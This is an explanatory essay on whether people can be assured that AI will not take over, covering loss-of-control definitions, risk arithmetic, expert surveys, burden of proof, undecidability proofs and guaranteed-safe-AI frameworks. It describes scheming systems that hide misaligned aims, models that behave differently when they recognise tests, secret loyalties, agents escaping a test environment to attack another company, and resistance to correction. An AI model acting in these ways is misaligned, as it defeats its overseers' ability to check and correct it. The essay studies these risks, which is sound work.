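# Can people be assured that AI will not take over? Proof, testing, verification and oversight

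## What would it mean to be assured that AI will not take over?

An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems gain decisive control over society against its people's will, and those people cannot reverse it. The idea predates computers. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) notes that Alan Turing pointed to Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) when he raised it in a piece published after his death. A European Union code of practice for general-purpose AI now includes loss of control among the four systemic risks to be assessed. A related danger is human power seizure, in which a person or small group uses AI to gain illegitimate control over a company, a state or the world.

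Assurance means justified confidence in a stated safety claim, based on evidence and argument that others can check. Its strongest form is a guarantee, which is either a proof of the claim or a proved upper bound on the probability of harm, under stated assumptions. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes how assurance works for aircraft flight controls and nuclear shutdown systems. Airline passengers benefit from it without seeing the evidence. Whether anyone can have the same confidence about AI depends first on which claim they want to be confident of.

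### Takeover, power seizure and slow loss of influence

Official texts mostly use the term "loss of control", which is broader and less settled than "takeover". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses it for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes cases where people passively cede control as well as cases where AI systems undermine it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, since enough disruption would be sufficient. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reviewed existing definitions and found no consensus that policymakers could use.

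Takeover is the narrower case in which AI systems end up in control. The *International AI Safety Report*'s definition excludes humans using AI to seize power, because if a general runs a coup with obedient AI systems, those systems remain under someone's control. The result could be about as bad for everyone else, so a useful assurance has to cover both AI takeover and human power seizure.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a different outcome, in which people lose influence without anyone seizing power. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people tolerably well because people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems need human work. Payments for labour have stayed at around 60 percent of US GDP for over a century. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, firms that keep people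 in charge lose to firms that do not, and workers no longer receive most of the income. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits then has little incentive to keep its citizens represented. Each loss of influence also makes the next harder to prevent, because companies can use their growing economic power to shape policy and opinion. People might stay rich in absolute terms while their influence shrinks, or AI systems might outbid them for land and energy.

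None of this requires any AI system to coordinate with another or seek power. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume AI progress will continue without interruption. That assumption seems fair to question, since a long stall would leave economies dependent on human work. But if Kulveit and colleagues are right, aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions is not enough, and people could have excellent assurance against takeover and still lose their influence.

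### Why nobody can look up a model's aims

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. Its engineers set up a neural network, which is many layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. An algorithm then adjusts those strengths (the "weights") whenever the network makes a mistake, so the model's behaviour comes from training rather than from instructions the engineers wrote.

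The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how developers build an AI system in stages. In pre-training, they run the network through billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A language model learns here to predict missing or upcoming text. In post-training, developers show the model further examples chosen for a purpose, then reward outputs that people prefer or that a program can verify, and penalise others. Finally, they connect it to tools such as a web browser and a memory. A system that can use these to plan and act towards a goal over many steps, with little supervision, is called an AI agent.

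No one writes a goal into the network. Developers reward behaviour, which strengthens whatever internal process produced it. Different processes that produce the same behaviour in training can produce different behaviour later.

*Claude's Constitution* sets out the values that Anthropic intends for its Claude models, and the company uses the document in training. In it, Anthropic acknowledges that training is far from perfect and that a given version of Claude could turn out to have harmful values or mistaken views. The document gives the example of a model trained always to recommend professional help on emotional topics, even where this does not serve the person asking. The model may learn the much broader lesson that it cares more about covering itself than about the person's needs.

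Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. It can be harmless or silly, as with an imagined cleaning robot that keeps dumping the same dirt so that it can clean it up again. Scheming is the kind of misalignment that makes assurance hard. A scheming system covertly pursues misaligned aims while appearing to comply, so its good behaviour under observation looks just like that of a system with good aims. The usual argument for why such a system might seek control is that resources, survival and freedom from interference help with almost any goal.

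There is some experimental evidence for all this, but it is weak. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of eight relevant properties and judged loss of control "weakly plausible", a rating of the quality and direction of the evidence rather than a probability. Strategic deception had the broadest support, though it remains unclear whether the experiments caught deliberate deception or models matching patterns in artificial prompts. No study gave strong grounds for expecting its results to hold in real use. Uuk and colleagues covered systems available up to mid-2025, which they describe as a generation behind the frontier.

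### Five claims in place of one

"AI will not take over" is too vague to check. It combines at least five claims, which are about different things and hold for different lengths of time. Below, "operator" means whoever controls how an AI system is trained, instructed or used, including company leaders and governments.

| Claim | What it covers | How long it holds |
|---|---|---|
| The system could not do it | One model, with its tools and access | Until the model, tools or access change |
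| It could be stopped | One deployment, with its defences and the people on watch | While the defences hold and no copy exists outside them |
| It would not try | One trained model, in every situation it may meet | Until further training changes it |
| Its operators would not direct it to | The people in control of that system | Until those people or their incentives change |
| No one else will build one that does | Every other developer, in every country | Indefinitely |

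For a single system, a seizure of control needs three things: the ability, an attempt (from the system's own aims or on someone's orders), and a failure to stop it. In symbols,

P(seizure) = P(able) × P(attempt, given able) × P(not stopped, given able and attempting).

One factor that is reliably very low is therefore enough. If a system is plainly too weak to take control, its intentions don't matter. But each factor has to be estimated given the ones before it. Suppose a developer estimates three factors separately at 1 in 100 and multiplies them to get one in a million. A system able to take control is probably also good at evading the people who would stop it, so the last factor could be close to 1, and the true product would be nearer 1 in 10,000. Bloomfield and Rushby give the same warning about ordinary safety engineering. If two protective systems each fail once in 10,000 demands,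 they would fail together once in 100 million if their failures were independent, but engineers have no feasible way to validate that independence.

Inability has been the easiest of the five to defend, but it becomes harder to defend as AI systems improve. The *International AI Safety Report* judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control, based on evidence published before December 2025. It added that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, which could hide dangerous capabilities. Recent gains have also come increasingly from post-training and from using more computing power when a model runs, so a claim of inability can become false without anyone pre-training a new model.

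Anyone who claims that people could stop an AI system should also state what stopping it would cost. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* separates cases where regaining control is extremely costly from cases where it is impossible, and the difference matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether to shut a system down. Some decisions also remove the option of stopping a system. For example, once a developer publishes a model's weights for download, nobody can recall them.

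Only the claim that a system would not try to take over keeps its value as systems become more capable. It also has the widest scope, because it has to hold in situations that no one has tested. It depends on the claim about operators too, since a perfectly obedient model would never seize control for itself but would help its operator do so if asked. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a law review essay, quotes Anthropic's answer, which is that Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. Claude can refuse without resisting oversight, and the constitution also tells it not to undermine people's ability to oversee and correct it. A secret loyalty, which is a hidden disposition trained into a model to serve a particular person or group, would lead the model to help them when it should refuse.

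No company can vouch for other developers. The *Singapore Consensus* notes that loss of control could also result from people deliberately releasing highly agentic systems, and a careful developer's evidence about its own models doesn't show whether another developer will do that.

### Four grades of assurance

Suppose a company lets an AI agent run its computer systems, including installing updates, managing accounts and restarting servers. The directors want to know that the agent will not lock the staff out. They could have any of four grades of assurance, which differ in how strongly the evidence supports that claim.

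**Proof.** Engineers place a small program between the agent and the machines to pass or block each command. They prove mathematically that the program never passes a command that removes the staff's administrator accounts. This guarantee holds only if every command goes through the program and the hardware works as described. It does not cover an agent that persuades an employee to remove the accounts.

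**Statistical bound.** The company runs the agent for 10,000 hours, about 14 months, and sees no lockout. Bloomfield and Rushby give the rule of thumb that after *n* hours without failure, and with no other information, the chance of another *n* hours without failure is about even. If a thousand companies then adopt the agent and run it around the clock, together they will run it for another 10,000 hours in ten hours. Engineers would need around 115,000 years of operation to support, by testing alone, the airliner standard of about one catastrophic failure per billion hours. They avoid this because they understand the design, which gives them good reason to think it free of faults before testing begins. The calculation also assumes that future hours resemble the tested ones, and this is false if the agent behaves differently when it recognises a test.

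Assurance can take the form of a structured argument, which engineers call an assurance case. For example, a company's engineers might claim that staff can always regain control from an AI agent within an hour. They would support this with smaller claims, such as that staff hold separate credentials the agent cannot reach, that backups sit on a disconnected machine, and that the team restored everything in 40 minutes during drills. Each smaller claim rests on evidence that a critic can challenge. A safety case is an assurance case that argues a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. Bloomfield and Rushby set a very high bar for assurance cases, which is that no credible new information should be able to change the verdict.

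**Trust in an institution.** The directors buy the agent from a reputable developer whose auditor has signed off and which the courts could hold liable. Bloomfield and Rushby borrow a distinction from the security writer Bruce Schneier. People trust a friend to post a letter because they know the friend, and they trust the postal service because rules and laws constrain it. An agent's pleasant chat can lead people to trust it as they would a friend, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider misplaced for a machine. Trust in an institution can count as assurance, but only as far as outsiders can check its record and incentives.

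Stronger grades of assurance often cover narrower claims. The proof covers one kind of command, while trust in the developer loosely covers everything the agent might do. Some grades also suit some of the five claims better than others. Nobody can prove a theorem about who will run a company in five years, so confidence about operators and rival developers will probably have to come from argument and institutions.

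### Trusting the AI, or surrounding it

Engineers can seek that confidence in the AI component itself or in the system around it. In the first approach, which Bloomfield and Rushby call the trustworthiness perspective, engineers train the component carefully, test and analyse it, and base their confidence on the results. Bloomfield and Rushby favour the second, the dependability perspective, in which engineers place little or no confidence in the AI component. They argue that engineers need to understand critical parts almost completely, and that nobody understands a trained system that well. Engineers therefore surround it with simpler parts, or "guards", that they do understand. Real designs fall somewhere between the two.

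Their clearest example is a drone that an AI system flies inside a fixed block of airspace. A conventional navigation unit checks the drone's position, and a conventional guidance unit takes over if it strays, so the protection doesn't depend on how the AI behaves. Nuclear plants use a series of such protections: a control system for normal running, a limitation system that keeps the plant within safe limits, and a shutdown system that provides the strong assurance. The permission-checking program in the company example is the same kind of guard.

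A guard needs accurate information about its situation. Position is easy to measure, but a guard for a self-driving car has to recognise pedestrians, which usually takes machine learning, so the guard has the same problem as the system it guards. Guarding general-purpose models is harder still, since a guard may be unable to tell whether a request to rewrite an essay comes from a struggling non-native speaker or a plagiarist. For systems that match or exceed people in all areas, Bloomfield and Rushby judge guarding infeasible and ask instead whether the systems' goals match human ones.

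Uuk and colleagues are more hopeful, and hold that sufficient safety measures might keep even an unaligned system under control. The disagreement is partly about how much assurance is enough, since Bloomfield and Rushby want near certainty and others would settle for less. It is also about how much a guard must understand. In the company, only a few things need protecting (some accounts, the backups, a power switch), and a conventional program can recognise them all. No one has such a list for a whole society, and a system that gained influence by persuading people might never touch anything on one.

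## How much assurance should be required before such systems are built?

Aviation regulators set the standard for catastrophic airliner failures at about one in a billion per flight hour. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, applies it separately to each "catastrophic failure condition", meaning each way an airliner's systems could fail and kill two or more people. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's benchmarks are one accident that damages the reactor core per 10,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year) and one large early release of radioactive material per 100,000 reactor-years. These benchmarks guide the commission's decisions but are not strict legal limits.

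The aviation figure comes from fairly rough estimates. In the 1960s, British officials certifying Concorde put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft system failures caused a tenth of them. That gave a ceiling of one in ten million for all system failures. Checking the total was impractical, so they assumed an aircraft had at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the ceiling, or one in a billion per flight hour. The FAA still uses the figure because aircraft built to it, with other precautions, have proved acceptably safe in service.

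### Why these limits transfer poorly to AI

The British officials began with a record of crashes, but no AI takeover has happened. That is weak evidence about future systems, because past systems were not capable of one.

Measuring risk per hour of operation is also a problem. At one failure in ten million hours, a fleet that flies ten million hours a year could lose an aircraft to system failure every year. Regulators can accept that because investigators find the cause and engineers fix it in the other aircraft. After an irreversible takeover, nobody could correct anything. If the limit were made stricter in proportion to the harm, no test could show that a system met it. If one in a billion per hour is right for 200 deaths, the limit for eight billion deaths is about one in 40 quadrillion per hour.

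Even an aircraft design that meets the FAA's numerical limit on the probability of failure on paper falls short if experience indicates that the failure can occur. The FAA also requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, almost regardless of how unlikely that failure is, and this rule seems more useful for AI. A developer that relied only on its model having good aims would break it, because one mistake in training could cause a catastrophe.

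### Twenty systems at 1 percent each

The Concorde officials divided a total among its sources, and the same arithmetic matters for AI. Suppose developers build 20 systems, each with a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and the risks are independent. The chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (1 − 0.01)^20 ≈ 0.18,

or about 18 percent. To keep the total at 1 percent, each system would have to stay below about 0.05 percent. A limit per system therefore means little unless somebody also limits the number of systems.

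Independence is doubtful, though, because developers use similar methods. If all 20 systems share one flaw, and so fail or succeed together, the chance that at least one fails is only 1 percent. If half of each system's risk comes from a shared flaw and half from its own, that chance is about 10 percent. Although correlation lowers the chance of any failure, it raises the chance that many systems fail at once, which makes it riskier to rely on some AI systems to catch others.

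How the risk adds up also depends on what the 1 percent represents. If it expresses doubt about a single fact common to all the systems, such as whether current training methods produce scheming, the twentieth system adds almost no risk beyond the first. If the risks from each system are closer to independent, the total risk keeps growing for as long as developers keep building.

### What experts estimate

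Nobody can measure the true figure, so the debate relies on surveys. The best known comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has polled AI researchers since 2016. In its latest round, the group emailed 19,874 researchers who had published in six leading venues and analysed 1,580 responses, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers an expert panel that answered in May and June 2026, and its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an older project that brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts over three rounds and let them see one another's reasons and revise their answers.

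| Who answered | What they estimated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 (Portfolio) | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment from AI, no end date | Median 10%, mean 18%; a quarter of them gave 25% or more |
| Expert panel, 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | An AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people by 2100 | Median 2% if AI progress to 2030 is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
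| 272 experts, late 2025 (Saeri and colleagues) | Catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities by 2030, without new safeguards | Mean 21.5% (95% interval 16.9 to 26.4) |
| 22 forecasters and specialists (Forecasting Research Institute) | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Concerned group 20%, sceptics 0.12% |

These respondents were answering different questions. Saeri and colleagues count either $100 billion of damage or a million deaths as catastrophic. AI Impacts asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reproduces that wording in full. None of the four questions was about takeover alone. A survey for the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* came closer, with 33 percent of respondents expecting AI to operate beyond human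 control within ten years, with no way to regain control. The experts whom Saeri and colleagues consulted also considered the danger from human operators, and gave catastrophic harm from centralised power more than a 10 percent chance by 2030, even with practical safeguards.

Only about one in ten of the researchers AI Impacts invited replied, and the group thinks frontier developers' staff are probably underrepresented. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the previous round. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many questions assumed the perspective of people who already feared extinction. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that it assigned three versions of the question at random, and that the median was 5 or 10 percent for each. This shows that the exact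 wording matters little, but every version still raised extinction, which was Dietterich's complaint. In the latest round, more respondents had substantial or extreme concern about AI-assisted false information (83 percent) than about powerful AI with badly set goals (46 percent).

Some insiders give much higher figures. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of human extinction at about 50 percent, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says it is at least 10 percent, which he calls "ridiculously high" in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Both spoke in an interview series by Palisade Research, a non-profit that found interviewees through its own contacts, so their views may not be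 typical.

I would not put weight on any one of these numbers, and Saeri and colleagues warn that theirs summarise beliefs, not measured frequencies. But the low estimates are less reassuring than they look. The sceptics' 0.12 percent, spread over the years to 2100, is about 1 in 60,000 a year, which is above the American benchmark for a large early release of radioactive material from one reactor.

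### Prohibition until safety is shown

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published a Statement on Superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. The statement, reproduced in the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it controllable, and until the public strongly supports it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counts over 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates. One signatory, writing in Asia Times, distinguishes the ban from the temporary pause that an open letter proposed in 2023. The ban would last until both conditions were met, however long that took.

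Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make the best-known argument for stopping in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that researchers can only practise on systems too weak to take over, so their methods will be untested in the conditions that arise with the first system strong enough to do so. If the methods fail then, researchers get no second attempt. Yudkowsky and Soares also think current methods would almost certainly fail, since training does not let developers choose a system's aims. A reader can doubt that failure is almost certain and still accept that researchers would have only one attempt.

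Critics reply that capabilities improve in steps, so each system resembles the last and lessons carry over. But if a system behaves well because it is too weak to gain from misbehaving, people may learn little from it about how a stronger one would behave.

Requiring consensus that superintelligence is safe could make a ban permanent, because a field as divided as AI research might never agree. AI Impacts asked researchers which global pace of development over the next five years would make them most optimistic. Portfolio reports that 34 percent chose faster, 29 percent the current pace and 34 percent slower. Supporters of a ban can answer that engineers do agree that airliners are safe, and that narrower AI tools could still bring many of the benefits in the meantime. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports a Politico survey of 2,064 US adults in which 48 percent favoured a pause and 31 percent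 opposed one. A ban would also need enforcement in every country able to build superintelligence.

### A ceiling that developers must show they meet

Governments could instead allow development but require each developer to show that its risk falls below a stated limit. In his talk *AI: What If We Succeed?*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that developers should bear this burden of proof. He imagines an aviation industry that bred ever larger birds to carry passengers. The FAA refuses to certify the birds because they keep eating the passengers or dropping them in the ocean, and it tells the breeders to come back with proof of safety. Russell thinks AI companies have likewise chosen a technology whose safety nobody can make confident statements about, and that the public has no duty to lower its standards for them.

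"Safe" is too vague to prove, so Russell would begin with "red lines", behaviors that are clearly unacceptable, such as AI systems copying themselves without permission or breaking into other computers. Developers would have to show in advance that their systems will not cross these lines, with a detector and an off switch as backup.

Russell does not set a numerical limit on acceptable risk in his talk. The physicist Max Tegmark has proposed that companies calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that people lose control of advanced AI. It is named after Arthur Compton, who worked on the first atomic bomb. According to the novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed him in 1959, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had exceeded about three in a million.

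Compton's colleagues could work from the physics of nuclear reactions, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. Tegmark's own estimate of the risk in 2025 was about 90 percent, some 750 times the sceptics' figure above. A developer could pick whatever assumptions gave a low estimate. If the ceiling were as low as Compton's, no developer could currently provide evidence of meeting it, so the rule would work much like a prohibition, though it would not separately require public consent.

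### The argument from competition

Many people who take the risk seriously still favour building, with safeguards, because rivals would build anyway. Suppose the chance of takeover is 5 percent if a careful developer builds the system first and 10 percent if a careless one does. If the careful developer stops and the careless one is certain to continue, the risk doubles. Anthropic used this reasoning in 2026 when it dropped its pledge to pause when safeguards were inadequate. Governments reason similarly. The Blaze reports that President Trump rejected Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence on the grounds that America should lead the race.

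The argument depends on how likely the rival is to continue. With the numbers above, stopping is safer if that chance is below one half. The argument also assumes that the careful developer does not make the race worse, which seems optimistic, since a strong competitor gives everyone else a reason to hurry. Experts in the study by Saeri and colleagues rated competitive dynamics and dangerous capabilities as the joint most severe of 24 risks.

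Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace of AI development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI endorsed the call. Irving's response, as SMARTmania reports it, was that companies overstate how far slowing down is purely a coordination problem and that they could stop unilaterally. Calls like Amodei's at least suggest that the rivals' behaviour is open to negotiation.

Competition is a better argument for building advanced AI when the fear is that people will use it to seize power, because a hostile state with obedient and far superior AI might dominate everyone else. But winning the race would not protect citizens from their own leaders. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a roughly 25 percent chance that rapid AI progress would make two of today's eight largest democratic economies authoritarian by 2040.

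### The case that takeover is too implausible

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the premise of these demands. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) argues that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adapt slowly. It also distinguishes a system's capability from its power, since a system must be given access before it can do great harm, and argues that companies will first want to see it perform reliably in less important work. Elsewhere they argue that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy, because forecasters have neither past cases nor a tested theory. They favour making society more resilient instead, and warn that tight restrictions could concentrate AI in a few hands.

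Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argues that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate, that humans have this wish because they evolved as social animals, and that engineers need not build it into machines. He also thinks today's language models are the wrong route to human-level AI, and Russell partly agrees. On the fear that AI will rapidly improve itself, *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) notes that some programs can already test and adopt changes to themselves, but that this does not demonstrate a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence.

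These arguments weaken confident predictions of doom, but they are less convincing as reasons to ask for little assurance. A scheming system would perform reliably in unimportant work to gain access to important work. LeCun's point about evolution does not answer the worry that control is useful for almost any goal. Companies also do not always decide what access an AI system has. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left an isolated test environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face. That was very far from a takeover, and Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly call it a familiar kind of security failure. Finally, if probability estimates are too unreliable to justify restrictions, they cannot show that restrictions are unnecessary either.

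### Who has to prove what

Suppose a government sets a ceiling of 1 percent on the risk of AI takeover, and credible estimates for a new system run from 0.12 to 20 percent. Whether the system is built then depends on who bears the burden of proof, because the estimates fall on both sides of the ceiling. The developer can build it if critics must show that it is too dangerous, but not if the developer must show that it is safe enough.

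The usual reason for placing the burden of proof on the developer is that wrongly stopping a safe system delays its benefits, while wrongly approving a dangerous one may do irreversible harm. Delay does harm too, including the deaths of people whom better medicine would have saved. Suppose a ten-year delay would lose 2 percent of the total value advanced AI could bring, and takeover would lose all of it. Waiting is then worthwhile if ten years of research would lower the risk of takeover by more than about 2 percentage points. Halving a 5 percent risk would meet that threshold, since it removes 2.5 points. If the risk were 20 percent and research could not reduce it, there would be no reason to wait, though there might be reason never to build the system.

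Fairness is another reason to require assurance first, since people who would bear the harm without having chosen the risk can reasonably ask for evidence that the systems are safe. Experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues judged AI users and the public most vulnerable to AI's risks, and developers and governments most responsible for dealing with them. A commenter on *Statement on Superintelligence* (plex, 2025) quotes a poll in which 64 percent opposed developing superhuman AI before it is proven safe, and 5 percent supported fast, unregulated development.

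A strict burden of proof need not stop ordinary AI development. The developer of a weak system can meet it easily by showing that the system lacks the ability to take control. The burden becomes hard to meet only when a system is capable enough that this claim is no longer credible, which is also when a mistake could be permanent. For such systems, Russell wants the evidence to be a mathematical guarantee.

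## Can it be proved mathematically that an AI system will not seize control?

An old result in computer science is an obstacle to Russell's mathematical guarantee. It shows that no procedure can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether that program will do harm. This does not mean that a powerful AI system can never be proved safe, although some researchers have drawn that conclusion. Most of the difficulty in proving safety is in stating what "safe" means and describing the world the system acts on.

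### Why no test works for every program

In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop or run forever. This is called the halting problem. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) adapts his argument to AI. If a verifier could read any model's code and correctly report whether all its outputs will be acceptable, somebody could write a model that runs a copy of the verifier on the model's own code, then behaves well if the verifier reports that it is unsafe and badly if the verifier reports that it is safe. The verifier would be wrong either way, so no such verifier can exist.

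Henry Gordon Rice generalised the result in 1953. He proved that if some programs behave in a certain way and others do not, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it behaves that way. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, notes that Rice's theorem does not cover how a program is written, and that an algorithm can easily decide whether a program's description has at most 100 states. The theorem applies to safety because safety depends on what a program does.

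Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, give the version that attracted most press attention. Their proof has four steps.

1. Assume that a procedure called Harm can take any program and input, and always say correctly whether running them will harm people.
2. Take any program T and input I. Write a new program that runs T on I in isolation and, if T ever stops, carries out some explicit harmful act.
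3. The new program does harm if T stops, and does none if T runs forever.
4. Asking Harm about the new program therefore reveals whether T stops. Turing showed that no procedure can do this for every T and I, so Harm cannot exist.

To extend this result to superintelligence, they assume that such a machine could run any program and that its input could be as complex as the state of the world. It follows that no algorithm can contain it in every case. But the theorem does not rule out a checker that may sometimes be wrong, so they conclude that in practice people would, in the best case, have to accept an error rate that is "arbitrarily small, yet positive", as aviation regulators do.

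### Proving things about one program

The main reply, given in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) from CSER, a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, is that Rice's theorem rules out a single test for all programs, but engineers can still prove things about a particular program, especially one they have written to be easy to analyse. In the same way, mathematicians can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can settle every mathematical statement.

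A verifier can also be allowed to answer "not shown". It then certifies a program only when it finds a proof, and rejects all others. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) proves that any such verifier must reject some safe programs. Even a device that solved the halting problem for ordinary programs would only move the limit up by one level. Rejecting safe programs is a tolerable error for a government worried about takeover, because the verifier never approves a dangerous system, but a developer whose safe system it rejected would disagree.

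A neural network of fixed size always finishes its calculation, so in principle a verifier could try every input. Melo and colleagues point out that an input of L bits has 2^L possible values. A prompt of only 125 characters is 1,000 bits, which allows about 10^301 possibilities, too many to check. They suggest filtering the outputs instead. A "judge" program examines each output and replaces any that it rejects with a harmless default, so the combined system always satisfies the judge. This works for any model that always finishes, but somebody has to write a judge that recognises harm.

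Agents bring back much of the original problem. An agent runs a model in a loop, and nothing about the model guarantees that the loop will end or that individually acceptable outputs will have an acceptable combined result. Melo and colleagues propose a fixed limit on the number of steps. CSER suggested that engineers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs, but today's agents routinely write and run code. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) finds that the safety of agents with tools is decidable only under strict constraints, and becomes undecidable again if any one of them is lifted. For example, a checker that examines only a set number of a program's steps would miss programs that do something dangerous later.

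Gumbau Mezquita proves that no algorithm can tell in general whether a self-modifying system that is safe now will still be safe after its next modification. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) similarly shows that no algorithm can decide whether an agent that an attacker has arbitrarily altered will ever stop accepting correction and shutdown. But Nayebi shows that a verifier can efficiently certify that the agent will keep accepting them for a limited period. Developers could also require a fresh proof before each modification takes effect. Gumbau Mezquita regards such restrictions as giving up some of the system's generality, which seems right, though many people would gladly accept that loss.

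### Yampolskiy's wider claim

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2022) argues for a broader conclusion, drawing on evidence from several fields, that advanced AI "cannot be fully controlled". In an earlier version, *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he acknowledges that the proof by Alfonseca and colleagues covers only arbitrary programs, so his case does not depend on it alone. On the burden of proof, he says in Daily Philosophy's *The Uncontrollability of AI* that computer scientists normally check that a problem is solvable before investing in it, and that nobody has published even a rigorous argument that the AI control problem can be solved.

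Yampolskiy's own article, *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, quotes a reply from Yudkowsky, who argues that calling friendly AI theoretically impossible is a claim about every possible design for a mind, including human minds, some of which are kind and would like to be kinder. Yudkowsky says "impossible" can mean either that a mathematical proof from stated axioms rules something out or that "I can't see any way to do that", and that he has only ever meant the latter. He is still not optimistic, since he expects current methods to fail.

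Much of the disagreement comes from the word "fully". Nobody fully controls an army or a large company. A proof that the chance of takeover is below one in a million would not establish full control, but it would give far more assurance than anyone has now. The burden-of-proof argument is stronger. The lack of a proof that control is possible does not show that it is impossible, but it is a good reason for developers not to assume that a solution will be found in time.

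### The three parts of a guarantee

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes what a guarantee would consist of. Its authors include Russell, Tegmark and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. A "guaranteed safe" system has a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable. It also has a verifier, which either proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model or puts a bound on the probability that it fails to.

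For example, an AI system might have to keep a drone within 10 metres of the centre line of a corridor. Let x be the drone's distance from the line in metres, with negative values to the left. Each second the controller makes a correction u, and then a gust of wind moves the drone by w.

- World model: next x = x + u + w, where no gust moves the drone more than 5 metres.
- Safety specification: x always stays between −10 and 10.
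- Controller: u = −x/2, so it takes the drone halfway back to the line.

The verifier's proof is short. If the drone is within 10 metres of the line now, the controller brings it within 5 metres and the gust then pushes it at most 5 metres further away, so it is within 10 metres a second later. The same is true of every later second, so the drone never leaves the corridor. The proof covers every possible sequence of gusts up to the limit, which no programme of test flights could do.

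Real wind has no strict limit. Suppose that in any given second, whatever has happened before, the chance of a gust above 5 metres is at most one in a million. Dalrymple and colleagues give a rule for this case. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe over n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n.

Over an hour's flight, the proof guarantees a probability of at least (1 − 0.000001)^3600, or about 99.64 percent, that the drone stays in the corridor. Over a year of continuous flight, the guaranteed probability falls almost to zero. The drone might still stay in the corridor, but the proof no longer gives any reason to expect it. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest approving systems for a limited period and verifying them again before each renewal, with a safe way to shut down if verification fails.

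They grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Component | Bottom of the scale | Part of the way up | Top of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0 to 5) | None, so assumptions stay hidden in the training data | 3: causal models that human experts have fully audited | 5: none needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |
| Safety specification (0 to 7) | None | 3: hand-written rules for a few properties that are easy to express | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
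| Verifier (0 to 10) | No numerical guarantee | 4: an automated search for inputs that make the system fail | 10: a sound bound on failure, with a proof short enough for people to read |

Dalrymple and colleagues say that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above, and they place tests, including standardised ones, at lower levels. At level 8, engineers know how much of the range of possible situations they have not yet covered. At level 9, they have a sound bound on the probability of failure.

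### How large a network can tools verify?

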